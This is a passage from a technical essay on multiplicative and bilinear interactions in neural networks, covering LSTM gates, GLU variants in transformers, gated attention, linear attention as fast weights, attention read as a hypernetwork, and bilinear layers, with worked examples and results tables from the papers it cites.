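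The term f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ is bilinear in the gate and the memory, with a diagonal tensor, but not in the input and the memory, because the gate is a sigmoid of the input. The term i ⊙ g is further from the bilinear form, since i and g are both squashed functions of the same xₜ and hₜ₋₁.

### Recurrent products without a squashed gate

Sigaud and colleagues compare the LSTM's gate to a transistor that switches a current on or off, and describe multiplying two signals as the more general operation. Some recurrent networks use this general operation directly. A tensor RNN has a separate recurrent matrix for each possible input symbol, so it is the full multiplicative layer with a one-hot context. These matrices would need many weights, 205 × 1,900² = 740 million for text with 205 different byte values and a state of 1,900 units.

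The multiplicative RNN, from 2011, replaces the tensor with the low-rank form, applied to the input x and the previous state h:

m = (Ax) ⊙ (Bh), followed by Cm + Dx.

With 1,900 products, A, B and C together have about 7.6 million weights. Since x is one-hot, Ax selects a column of A, so every symbol has its own learned scales, which can be negative or larger than 1. In Cm + Dx, Cm is exactly bilinear in x and h, and Dx is linear in x. The network then applies a nonlinearity such as tanh, so the new state is not bilinear.

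Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, argue that an LSTM gate controls how much information flows, while these products, the linear gates of a multiplicative RNN, change the transition according to the input. The sigmoid makes an LSTM gate easier to control but less expressive. Multiplicative RNNs had performed worse than LSTMs, perhaps because they lack an easy way to carry information past their complicated transitions. Krause and colleagues therefore combined the two designs by feeding m, in place of hₜ₋₁, into an LSTM's gates and candidate, which takes five recurrent matrices instead of four. In later experiments, they also initialized the forget gate's bias to 3, which starts the gate near 0.95.

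On a benchmark of Wikipedia text and markup, the combined network had a loss of 1.42 bits per character, compared with 1.53 for a two-layer LSTM, and it did better at every size tested from about 3 to 20 million parameters. Krause and colleagues suspected that it recovered faster after unexpected characters. The two networks did about equally badly on the 10% of characters they predicted worst, but on the next character the combined network's loss was 2.26 bits and the LSTM's was 2.48. This gap is twice the overall gap, but both networks also have higher losses at these points. The LSTM's loss was 10% higher than the combined network's after an unexpected character and 8% higher overall, so faster recovery accounts for only a small part of the advantage. With regularization and 46 million parameters, the combined network reached 1.24 bits per character, while a carefully tuned four-layer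 LSTM of the same size reached 1.30.

A simpler change replaces the plus sign between the two projections in the usual sum, Wx + Uh + b, with an elementwise product, giving Wx ⊙ Uh + b. *On Multiplicative Integration with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes each projection as the gate of the other. The change adds no parameters. Each entry of the product is a rank-1 bilinear form, because it multiplies one weighted sum of x by one weighted sum of h. Most of the paper's experiments used a more flexible version that restores the linear terms with a few extra vectors of coefficients.

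In one of their experiments, multiplication greatly improved a recurrent network that had no elementwise nonlinearity in its recurrence. On the Penn Treebank, the network without a tanh needed more than 2 bits per character when it added its projections, and 1.48 when it multiplied them. Putting the tanh back improved the multiplicative network to 1.39. For a fixed text, the update without a tanh is still linear in the state, but after 50 characters the state contains products of up to 50 input-dependent factors. On a different sample of Wikipedia text, the method also improved an LSTM from 1.51 to 1.44 bits per character, with about 4 million parameters in each model. The LSTM version puts the product inside the sigmoids and the tanh, so it keeps the LSTM's squashed gates.

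### Gated linear units

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, applied gating to a network with no recurrence, which predicts each word from a fixed window of earlier ones. Their gated linear unit (GLU) computes

(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx),

where σ is the sigmoid and both projections may have biases. The input x thus supplies both the signal and the context that gates it.

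An earlier design also applied a tanh to Wx. Dauphin and colleagues removed it to let gradients through. When an entry of Wx is 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so even a fully open gate passes only about 1% of the gradient along that path. Without the tanh, the gate alone scales this gradient. In their experiments, GLU networks learned faster and predicted better than networks with tanh, ReLU or the earlier gate. After 100 hours of training on a corpus of nearly a billion words, the GLU network's perplexity was about 5 points lower than the ReLU network's.

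"Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks" also tested the gated linear unit (GLU) without its sigmoid, which leaves the bilinear layer (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). A linear network had a perplexity of 115, the bilinear one reached 61, and the GLU lowered it by another 20 points. In this network, most of the gain over a linear model came from the product, but the sigmoid also mattered a great deal.

### Shazeer's comparison

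A transformer alternates attention with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. The original feedforward layer multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and the ReLU with a gated unit:

FFN(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ φ(Vx)).

*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls V the gate projection, W the up projection and P the down projection. The variants differ only in the function φ. GLU uses the sigmoid, ReGLU uses ReLU, and the bilinear version uses no function. SwiGLU uses Swish, also called SiLU, which is aσ(a). GEGLU uses GELU, which is aΦ(a), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. Swish and GELU are smooth functions close to ReLU.

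Shazeer tested the gated layers in the base version of T5, a transformer that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. Its encoder and decoder have 12 layers each, with token vectors of 768 entries. The original feedforward layer has 3,072 hidden units. Since the gated layers have three matrices instead of two, Shazeer reduced their hidden units to 2,048, which gives every version 4,718,592 weights per feedforward layer. He trained each model for 524,288 steps and then fine-tuned it on language-understanding tasks, including those in GLUE and SuperGLUE.

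| Feedforward layer | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |

All five multiplicative layers beat all three ordinary layers on log-perplexity. GEGLU's log-perplexity is 0.044 lower than ReLU's, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from 5.35 to 5.12. The bilinear layer achieves two-thirds of this gain without any activation function. Shazeer measured the noise by training four shorter runs of each version, and their log-perplexities had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. The advantage of gating is therefore clear, but the difference between SwiGLU and GEGLU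 is too small to rank them. The fine-tuning scores are noisier, with standard deviations of about 0.2 on GLUE and 0.4 on SuperGLUE in earlier T5 runs. On GLUE, the bilinear layer did no better than ReLU.

The bilinear layer had better log-perplexity than the GLU here, whereas Dauphin and colleagues had found the reverse by a wide margin, possibly because their networks had little nonlinearity apart from the gates, while a transformer also has attention and normalization. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons are still poorly understood.

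SwiGLU has become the usual choice in practice. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that the dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma uses GEGLU. None of these models, whose developers have publicly described their architectures, uses the purely bilinear version.

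### Where the bilinear form fails

In all these variants except the bilinear one, the gate is a nonlinear function of x, so no finite third-order tensor describes the layer. For example, if a GLU unit without biases has gate input a and gated signal b, multiplying x by a number t makes its output tb · σ(ta). When a is positive and b is not zero, this output grows in proportion to t as t increases, and approaches 0 as t goes to minus infinity. A layer built from a third-order tensor, linear terms and a bias can't do this, because its output is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2, and a polynomial that approaches 0 in one direction is 0 everywhere. Tensors of higher order fail for the same reason. The product is still bilinear in its two factors, Wx and σ(Vx), as with any nonlinear embedding.

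For small gate inputs, a tensor can come close. Near zero, the sigmoid is approximately a straight line, σ(a) ≈ ½ + a/4, so

b · σ(a) ≈ b/2 + ab/4.

When its gate inputs are small, a GLU behaves like half of a linear layer plus a quarter of a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of the input x.

| Gate input a | σ(a) | ½ + a/4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52498 | 0.52500 | 0.00002 |
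| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.500 | 0.518 |
| −4 | 0.018 | −0.500 | −0.518 |

At a = 1 the approximation is 2.6% too high. At a = 4 it is 53% too high, and at a = −4 it has the wrong sign, so a gate that should be nearly closed would pass an inverted signal at half strength. Adding more terms improves the approximation only for gate inputs between −π and π, because the sigmoid's power series diverges beyond that range. The LSTM's forget gate needs inputs outside this range to reach values such as 0.98, which requires a gate input of about 3.9.

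SwiGLU is closer to a bilinear layer. Its gate function is aσ(a) ≈ a/2 + a²/4, so for small gate inputs the leading term of the unit is the product ab/2, with no linear term. An exact relation also holds at any size. Because σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1, the gate function satisfies SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a. Replacing x by −x in a layer without biases flips the signs of both a and b, so the sum of the unit's outputs at x and −x is

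b · SiLU(a) − b · SiLU(−a) = ab.

The average of the outputs at x and −x is exactly half the output of the corresponding bilinear unit. This also holds for ReGLU and GEGLU, because ReLU and GELU satisfy the same identity. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses identities that relate the responses at x and −x in a method for recovering such layers.

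The remaining part of the SwiGLU unit is (ab/2) · tanh(a/2), which no tensor captures. At a = 1, it is 46% as large as the bilinear part. At a = 4, it is 96% as large and nearly doubles the output, while at a = −4 it nearly cancels the bilinear part. How well the bilinear part describes a trained SwiGLU layer therefore depends on the gate inputs that occur on real text, which the weights alone do not determine.

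### Gates after attention

Language models can also gate the output of attention. Each attention head collects a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the current token and earlier ones, and an output matrix maps the results back to the token's state. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output Y by a gate computed from the current token's state X:

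Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XG),

where G is a learned matrix. They compared more than 30 variants. They placed the gate at five positions in the attention layer, used one gate per head or one per entry, shared gates between heads or kept them separate, and added the gating signal instead of multiplying by it. The main comparison used a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

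| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 |
| 4 more experts (feedforward blocks) | 400 million | 5.964 |
| Sigmoid gate on attention output, one per entry | 201 million | 5.761 |
| Sigmoid gate on attention output, one per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 |
| Sigmoid gate on values | 25 million | 5.820 |
| SiLU gate on attention output | 201 million | 5.822 |
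| SiLU branch added to attention output | 201 million | 5.821 |

The gate on the attention output worked best, raising accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. One gate per head adds almost no parameters yet beats both larger models without gates, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. The gain was smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feedforward layers in that model to keep the total size equal. Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a deeper 48-layer version diverged without the gate but trained well with it.

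Qiu and colleagues conclude that multiplying works better than adding. This is true of their best sigmoid gate, but the last two rows of the table compare multiplicative and additive versions with the same activation, position and number of parameters, and their perplexities are nearly identical. The multiplicative version did better on three of the four reported benchmarks and worse on the fourth. Much of the sigmoid gate's advantage may therefore come from its ability to close, not from multiplication in general.

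Qiu and colleagues attribute the benefit of gating to nonlinearity and sparsity. Their argument about nonlinearity concerns the matrix that computes the values and the output matrix, which maps each head's weighted average of those values back to the token's state. Without a gate, only the averaging separates the two matrices, so they act as a single low-rank matrix. A gate between them adds a nonlinearity that prevents this. Qiu and colleagues support the argument with two findings. Normalizing each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, reduced perplexity to 5.847, and a gate placed after the output matrix had almost no effect.

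Two other results don't fit this explanation so well. Adding a purely linear branch to the attention output still lowered perplexity to 5.882, more than half of the improvement from the best gate. A gate that does not depend on the input lowered perplexity to 5.917. Qiu and colleagues credit this second result to nonlinearity, but such a gate only multiplies each entry by a constant. The output matrix could absorb these constants, so the gate doesn't let the model represent any new functions, and its benefit must come from training.

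Sparsity here means that most gate values are close to 0. The best gate's values averaged 0.116. The sigmoid gives that value at an input of about −2, where its straight-line approximation is slightly negative. To test whether the gate needs to close, Qiu and colleagues used the gate 0.5 + 0.5σ, which is still nonlinear and input-dependent but never falls below ½. Its perplexity was 5.900, so about half the gain disappeared, and it did little better than the constant gate. This is good evidence that the gate needs to close, though the change also limits the gate's variation between inputs to a factor of 2 at most.

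Closing the gate also changed how the heads distributed attention. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. Many models place much of the weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The first token received 46.7% of attention on average in the model without gates, 4.8% with the best gate, and 45.1% with the gate that could not close. A gate on the values reduced it only to 29.7%, perhaps because that gate depends on the attended token rather than the query token.

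The gated model also performed better on very long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models further on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length the two scored about equally on a long-context benchmark. When they extended the range to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the models' position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that the ungated model relies on its attention sink and cannot adapt it to the new position encoding, but acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation.

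## Attention, where tokens are compared by products

Qiu and colleagues put their gate on the output of attention, but attention already multiplies signals twice before that point. Each head scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their vectors. It then turns the scores into weights, usually with the softmax function, and multiplies each token's value vector by its weight. The score is bilinear in the two tokens. The complete layer would be a cubic polynomial in the tokens without softmax, but softmax makes it non-polynomial.

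### The score

To update a token q, a head computes a query vector W_Q x_q and, for each token k that it may draw on, a key vector W_K x_k. Here x_q and x_k are the tokens' vectors, and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key:

s(q, k) = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k.

Most transformers also divide this score by the square root of the head's width. The score is linear in each token when the other is fixed. It is the low-rank form of the bilinear term, with a single output.

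The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product C = W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves C and every score unchanged. With token vectors of 512 entries and a head of width 64, W_Q and W_K together have 65,536 degrees of freedom, one per weight. The choice of M accounts for 4,096 of them, and the other 61,440 describe C, a 512 × 512 matrix of rank at most 64. Because the queries and keys change with M while C does not, C is a better basis for interpreting a head's scores than the queries or keys separately.

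C need not be symmetric. Take tokens a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) and the matrix

C = [0 2; 1 0].

The score is 2 when a is the query and b is the key, and 1 when the roles are reversed. Jayakumar and colleagues relate multiplicative layers to learned distance measures such as (x − z)ᵀC⁻¹(x − z), which contain the bilinear term −2xᵀC⁻¹z. Unlike a distance, which must be the same in both directions, an attention score can express a one-way relation.

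Transformers usually apply layer normalization to the tokens first, so the score is bilinear only in the normalized tokens. Many language models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions. This makes C depend on the distance between the tokens, but the score is still bilinear at any fixed distance.

### The product with the values

The head multiplies each token's value vector, W_V x_k, by a weight a(q, k) and adds up the results:

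y_q = Σₖ a(q, k) W_V x_k.

This sum is bilinear in the weights and the values. But the weights also depend on the tokens. In linear attention, which omits softmax, they are the scores themselves, so

y_q = Σₖ (x_qᵀ C x_k) W_V x_k.

Each term contains x_q once and x_k twice, so the layer is cubic in its tokens. If the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another, the output is linear in the first text and quadratic in the second.

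Jayakumar and colleagues discuss attention only briefly and cover only the product with the values. They describe attention as a mask, m ⊙ x, where m = f(x, z) is often bounded, and do not analyze how the model computes the mask. The stronger claim that attention consists of products throughout therefore depends on later papers.

*Poly-NL* (Babiloni, Marras and colleagues, 2021) shows that attention without softmax, applied to images, is a special case of a third-order polynomial in which each output is a weighted sum of all products of three input entries. Attention uses only products of one entry from the position being updated and two entries that share a position, and it applies the same weights at every position. For an image with 196 positions and 1,024 features at each, the general polynomial has more than 10²¹ weights, whereas attention has about 2.1 million, in two 1,024 × 1,024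 matrices.

Babiloni and colleagues designed a layer that needs less computation and uses the same products of three entries with different weights. It multiplies two projections of each position entry by entry, averages the results over the image, and uses the average to scale the features at every position. This scaling is the diagonal form, with a context computed from the whole image. On a standard test of outlining objects in photographs, adding an attention block raised the score for locating objects from 37.9 to 38.8, while the new layer raised it to 39.2, so explicit scores for pairs of positions were unnecessary, at least for this task.

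### Two tokens, with and without softmax

Softmax exponentiates the scores for one query and divides each result by their sum:

a(q, k) = exp s(q, k) / Σⱼ exp s(q, j).

The tokens a and b from above show what this changes. Suppose W_V is the identity, so each token's value is the token itself. Token a's scores are 0 with itself and 2 with b. The table shows the output for a in this case, when both tokens double in size, and when the context contains a second copy of a.

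| Context | Scores | Output without softmax | Softmax weights | Output with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0, 2 | (0, 2) | 0.119, 0.881 | (0.119, 0.881) |
| 2a, 2b | 0, 8 | (0, 16) | 0.0003, 0.9997 | (0.0007, 1.9993) |
| a, a, b | 0, 0, 2 | (0, 2) | 0.107, 0.107, 0.787 | (0.213, 0.787) |

Without softmax, the output is cubic in the tokens, so doubling them multiplies it by 8. With softmax, doubling the tokens roughly doubles the second entry and brings the first close to 0. If both tokens are multiplied by t, the first entry is t/(1 + exp(2t²)), which approaches 0 as t grows but is not 0 at t = 1. No polynomial in t does this, so no finite tensor of any order describes softmax attention.

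Without softmax, each token contributes separately, so the extra copy of a in the last row changes nothing because its score is 0. With softmax, the extra copy reduces the weight on b from 0.881 to 0.787, even though b's score is the same. Each softmax weight depends on every token in the context, so the output is no longer a sum of separate pairwise effects.

### Linear attention as fast weights

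Without softmax, the head can do the same calculation in a different order. The score is a number, so the term for token k can be written as a matrix applied to the query:

(W_V x_k)(W_K x_k)ᵀ W_Q x_q.

The first two factors, a column times a row, form an outer product, which is a matrix that contains every product of a value entry with a key entry. The query is the same in every term, so the head can add up these matrices first:

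F = Σₖ (W_V x_k)(W_K x_k)ᵀ, and y_q = F W_Q x_q.

In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) call F a fast weight matrix because each new token changes it, while W_Q, W_K and W_V stay fixed after training. They regard hypernetworks as a new name for Schmidhuber's fast weights. Outer products also make weights easier to generate, since the network only has to output two short vectors to change a whole matrix.

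Factoring out the learned matrices makes the link to the multiplicative layer explicit:

y_q = W_V S Cᵀ x_q, where S = Σₖ x_k x_kᵀ.

Linear attention is therefore exactly bilinear in the query token x_q and the matrix S, which acts as the context and is quadratic in the tokens. The output depends on the context tokens only through S, and different contexts can have the same S. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the identity matrix, and so do (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Given the same query, a linear attention head produces the same output for both contexts, whatever its weights. Replacing a context token with its negative also leaves the output unchanged, because the score and the value both change sign. Softmax attention can produce different outputs in both cases.

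The fast weight matrix has a fixed size of 4,096 numbers for a head of width 64. A list of keys and values grows by 128 numbers per token, so it exceeds this size after 32 tokens. Irie and Gershman point out that, without softmax, a model that stores the whole list is no more powerful than one that stores only the matrix. In their view, a transformer benefits from its growing memory because softmax can pick out one stored item sharply from many.

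Items stored in a fast weight matrix can interfere with each other. Suppose a network stores the value 3 under a key of length 1, and later stores 5 under the same key. If it simply adds the outer products, a query equal to that key returns 8. The delta rule instead reads out the old value and adds only the difference, 5 − 3 = 2, so the query returns 5. According to Irie and Gershman, models that use this rule consistently outperform purely additive ones, including on language. Other recent models multiply the whole matrix by a decay factor at each step, much like an LSTM's forget gate. In RetNet this factor is constant, in Mamba2 it depends on the input, and in Gated Linear Attention it also differs between rows of the matrix.

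Another approach keeps attention polynomial but raises its degree. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, a forum post, replaces softmax with the product of two separately learned scores for each pair of tokens. Each score contains both tokens once, and the value contains x_k again, so the layer has degree five. In language models with about 500 million parameters, this attention, combined with bilinear feedforward layers, needed about 4% more training data than the standard design to reach the same loss. The comparison is rough, since the new attention added about 10% more parameters and smaller models did much worse with it. The post estimates the true difference as between 15% worse and 10% better. Its models also normalize queries and keys, so they are not fully polynomial.

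### Several heads as a hypernetwork

Transformers use several attention heads in each layer. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, derived a second way to read attention as generated weights, which depends on having more than one head and works with or without softmax. Let Vₕ be the value matrix of head h, Oₕ its output matrix, and aₕ(q, k) its weight for a pair of tokens. The layer computes

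y_q = Σₕ Oₕ Σₖ aₕ(q, k) Vₕ x_k.

Every sum is finite, so the order can change:

y_q = Σₖ [ Σₕ aₕ(q, k) OₕVₕ ] x_k.

For each pair of tokens, the part in brackets is a matrix applied to x_k. This matrix is a weighted sum of H learned matrices OₕVₕ, one per head, and only the weights vary between pairs. This is a linear hypernetwork. Its context is the pair's list of H weights, which Schug and colleagues call the latent code. In the notation of the multiplicative layer, z is this list, x is x_k, and the third-order tensor is the stack of matrices OₕVₕ, with no linear terms or bias.

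For example, suppose a layer has two heads with

O₁V₁ = ½[1 1; 1 1] and O₂V₂ = ½[1 −1; −1 1].

For x_k = (6, 2), the first head's matrix gives (4, 4) and the second gives (2, −2). With a latent code of (1, 1), the layer adds these vectors and returns (6, 2), a copy of the token. With a code of (1, −1), it subtracts the second vector from the first and returns (2, 6), which swaps the token's entries. Two heads can thus perform different operations on different pairs of tokens. However, softmax weights are never negative, so a softmax layer with these two heads could copy the token but not swap its entries.

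Fast weights and Schug and colleagues' hypernetwork group the same sums differently:

| | Fast weights | Hypernetwork across heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over | tokens, within one head | heads, for one pair of tokens |
| Generated matrix | Σₖ (W_V x_k)(W_K x_k)ᵀ | Σₕ aₕ(q, k) OₕVₕ |
| Acts on | the query | the token k |
| Matrices in the sum | computed from the context | learned and fixed |
| Valid with softmax | no | yes |

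The hypernetwork reading holds however the heads compute their weights. In linear attention, each entry of the latent code is bilinear in the two tokens. With softmax, each entry is a nonlinear function of the whole context, so the layer is bilinear only after an embedding.

### Fuzzy logic and symbolic puzzles

The derivation shows that heads can combine operations, but not that they do so in trained transformers. Schug and colleagues suspected that they do, because a layer uses the same matrices for every pair of tokens, which should encourage it to learn reusable operations. Such reuse could help explain how transformers sometimes solve new combinations of familiar subtasks. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on two kinds of problem, leaving some combinations out of the training data.

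The first kind of task used fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, then "x₁ and not x₂" is min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. Each task was a function that joined several terms with "or", and each term joined all the variables, negated or not, with "and". With four variables there are 16 such terms and 120 possible pairs of terms. The model saw examples of a function's inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. Schug and colleagues held out up to 70% of the combinations of terms, but every term in a held-out combination also occurred in training.

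The second task was a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a 3 × 3 grid of figures. Each panel had four integers from 0 to 7, and each integer followed one of eight rules along the row. Under the addition rule, for example, 3 and 6 give 1, because the sum wraps around at 8. The model had to predict all four integers in the last panel. Schug and colleagues shuffled the integers within each column, so the model had to work out which ones belonged together. Eight rules allow 330 combinations of four if rules can repeat, and they held out a quarter of these combinations.

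With enough training data and large enough models, every type of attention tested solved about 80% of the puzzles with unseen combinations. In the fuzzy logic task, every type could also solve unseen combinations after enough examples. None could handle functions made of terms that never appeared in training, so the models had learned to recombine known terms but had not learned fuzzy logic in general.

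Schug and colleagues then examined the latent codes, using the weights that the heads give when the final token attends to itself. They trained a simple classifier to identify the subtask from these weights, and it also worked on combinations the transformer had never seen. In the puzzles, it worked best on codes from the later layers. The addition and subtraction rules had similar codes, which may mean the network used related operations for both.

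This is good evidence that the codes reflect the subtask, but weaker evidence that they control the computation. A token's score with itself depends on that token's state, and by the later layers that state must contain information about the rule for the model to answer correctly. Some of that information could appear in the scores even if the layer did not use them to select an operation.

Changing the architecture is a more direct test. Using a single head noticeably reduced accuracy on unseen puzzles. Schug and colleagues expected this because one head can only rescale one matrix, not combine several. But one head has only one set of weights over the context, so it also can't draw on different tokens for different purposes at the same time. The drop is consistent with their hypothesis, but this second limitation could also explain it.

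### A nonlinear value network

They also tried to strengthen the mechanism. In their variant, hypernetwork linear attention (HYLA), the latent code generates a small two-layer network for each pair of tokens instead of a single matrix:

y_q = Σₖ O(q, k) relu(V(q, k) x_k),

where V(q, k) = Σₕ aₕ(q, k)Vₕ and O(q, k) = Σₕ aₕ(q, k)Oₕ. HYLA has no softmax. It instead normalizes the list of scores for each pair across the heads, dividing it by its root mean square. The variant adds no parameters, because it uses the value and output matrices that attention already has.

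The table shows results on unseen combinations. The fuzzy logic column gives the percentage of variance explained with 70% of combinations held out, and the puzzle column gives the accuracy of four-layer models trained on 20 million puzzles. Each number is an average of three runs, followed by its standard error.

| Attention | Fuzzy logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.3 ± 2.3 | 56.6 ± 1.1 |
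| Linear | 59.9 ± 5.2 | 56.3 ± 1.1 |
| HYLA | 81.1 ± 7.8 | 69.1 ± 1.9 |
| HYLA without ReLU | 84.5 ± 5.3 | 56.5 ± 0.2 |
| HYLA without normalization | 81.3 ± 7.9 | 62.5 ± 5.7 |
| HYLA without either | 79.4 ± 7.4 | 56.3 ± 1.4 |
| HYLA with softmax as its normalization | 71.0 ± 7.1 | 38.2 ± 3.0 |

HYLA clearly improved on standard attention in both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. Schug and colleagues write that the fuzzy logic gain requires both the nonlinearity and the normalization, yet the version without either kept nearly all of it. The change that remains in this version is that the latent code appears twice, once in V(q, k) and once in O(q, k). Multiplying out the two sums gives

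Σₕ Σ_g aₕ(q, k) a_g(q, k) OₕV_g,

which combines the output matrix of every head with the value matrix of every other head. The eight-head models for fuzzy logic could therefore mix 64 matrices instead of 8. This supports the idea that richer generated weights help, but the nonlinear value network was unnecessary.

In the puzzles, by contrast, removing the ReLU eliminated the whole gain. A generated network with an extra layer reached 66.6%, no better than HYLA. Some of the benefit may also come from added capacity in general, since linear attention with mixtures of experts in place of its feedforward layers reached 64.3 ± 4.3%. In a mixture of experts, each token uses only a few of many feedforward networks.

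The algebra also applies to large language models, since any standard multi-head layer, of any size and with softmax, generates a matrix for each pair of tokens from a fixed set of learned matrices. The experiments do not show that large models use this mechanism to store and recombine operations. The largest models that Schug and colleagues trained had 50 million parameters, and they left the study of latent codes in large pretrained models to future work. HYLA does appear workable for language. After training on 130 billion tokens of web text, it predicted text better than linear attention and nearly as well as softmax attention.

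Two other findings are reasons for caution. HYLA did worse than ordinary attention on the puzzles when its own normalization was replaced with softmax, which large language models generally use. Schug and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which removing all but one head from some layers of trained transformers reduced performance only slightly, so those layers evidently did not depend much on combining heads. Schug and colleagues suggest that training may have left some heads unused, as often happens in networks built from separate modules.

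### Attention as a learner of pairwise interactions

Recent theory asks when training finds the right products. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, consider tasks in which every token affects every other, such as agents that may collide. The target for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ f(i, j) wⱼ,

where f(i, j) measures how strongly token j affects token i, and wⱼ describes the effect. They prove that one linear attention layer can represent every function of this kind exactly if the token vectors are as long as the vocabulary, and that shorter vectors are not enough.

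The construction uses C as a lookup table. If each token type has a one-hot vector, x_iᵀCx_j selects a single entry of C, so C can store all the values of f. C needs one weight for each pair of token types, regardless of sequence length, so 360 types require 129,600 weights.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also prove that a linear fully connected network would need more parameters, by a factor that grows with the square of the sequence length. But a linear network only adds up separate contributions from its tokens, so by the four-point test in the first section it can't represent an interaction, however many parameters it has. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks with nonlinearities, which are the more relevant comparison.

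Their results on training are more informative. For targets with a single output, they prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches zero training error if C starts at zero and every token type starts with a value above some positive number. The proof also requires that the layer can fit the data exactly, which rules out noise, and that the data vary enough to separate the effects of different tokens. If two types of token always appear together in equal numbers, for example, the data determine only the sum of their effects. Under similar conditions, a layer with zero training error also makes no errors on new sequences, or on sequences of other lengths if the same rule applies to them.

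They tested this with 20 agents at random positions on a ring of 360 places. For each agent, the layer had to predict a total penalty, with 1 added for every other agent close enough to collide with it. After training on 100,000 examples, its error was around 10⁻⁷, both for 20 agents and for groups of 2 to 40.

The learned matrices often looked nothing like the ones that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had designed by hand, although they computed the same function. The reason is easy to see with one-hot vectors, where token type j affects type i only through the product of the matrix entry Cᵢⱼ and the value wⱼ. Doubling wⱼ and halving column j of C therefore leaves the output unchanged. So the function that a linear attention layer computes does not determine even C, the matrix that fully determines the scores.

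These theorems do not extend directly to language models. Softmax attention returns an average of the values, so if every value is −1, its output is −1 no matter how many agents are nearby. A softmax layer would need another way to represent the number of collisions. The theorems also require much longer vectors than language models use in practice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's language models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but vectors of only 768 entries. They argue that shorter vectors introduce only a small approximation error, and prove an approximate version of their representation theorem.

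They used those language models to test attention with more products. One variant scores triples of tokens instead of pairs. In a model with one layer and one head, it reduced perplexity from 62.28 to 51.26 with the same number of parameters, but its computation grows with the cube of the text's length instead of the square. Another variant multiplies several pairwise scores together, and also multiplies several value vectors entry by entry. It needs hardly more computation than standard attention, but in three-layer models it only reduced perplexity from 28.70 to 27.97.

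## Bilinear layers, where the input multiplies itself

Attention multiplies the vectors of different tokens. A feedforward layer handles one token at a time, so if it multiplies two signals, both must come from the same vector x. The simplest layer of this kind is the bilinear layer,

g(x) = (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x),

usually followed by an output matrix P. It is a transformer's gated layer without the activation function, and in Shazeer's comparison it predicted text better than a ReLU layer and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Unlike those two, it has an exact description as a single third-order weight tensor.

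### The tensor and its symmetric part

Entry i of g(x) is a product of two weighted sums:

(Σⱼ (W₁)ᵢⱼ xⱼ)(Σₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ xₖ) = Σⱼₖ (W₁)ᵢⱼ(W₂)ᵢₖ xⱼxₖ.

The weight on the product xⱼxₖ is therefore

Bᵢⱼₖ = (W₁)ᵢⱼ(W₂)ᵢₖ,

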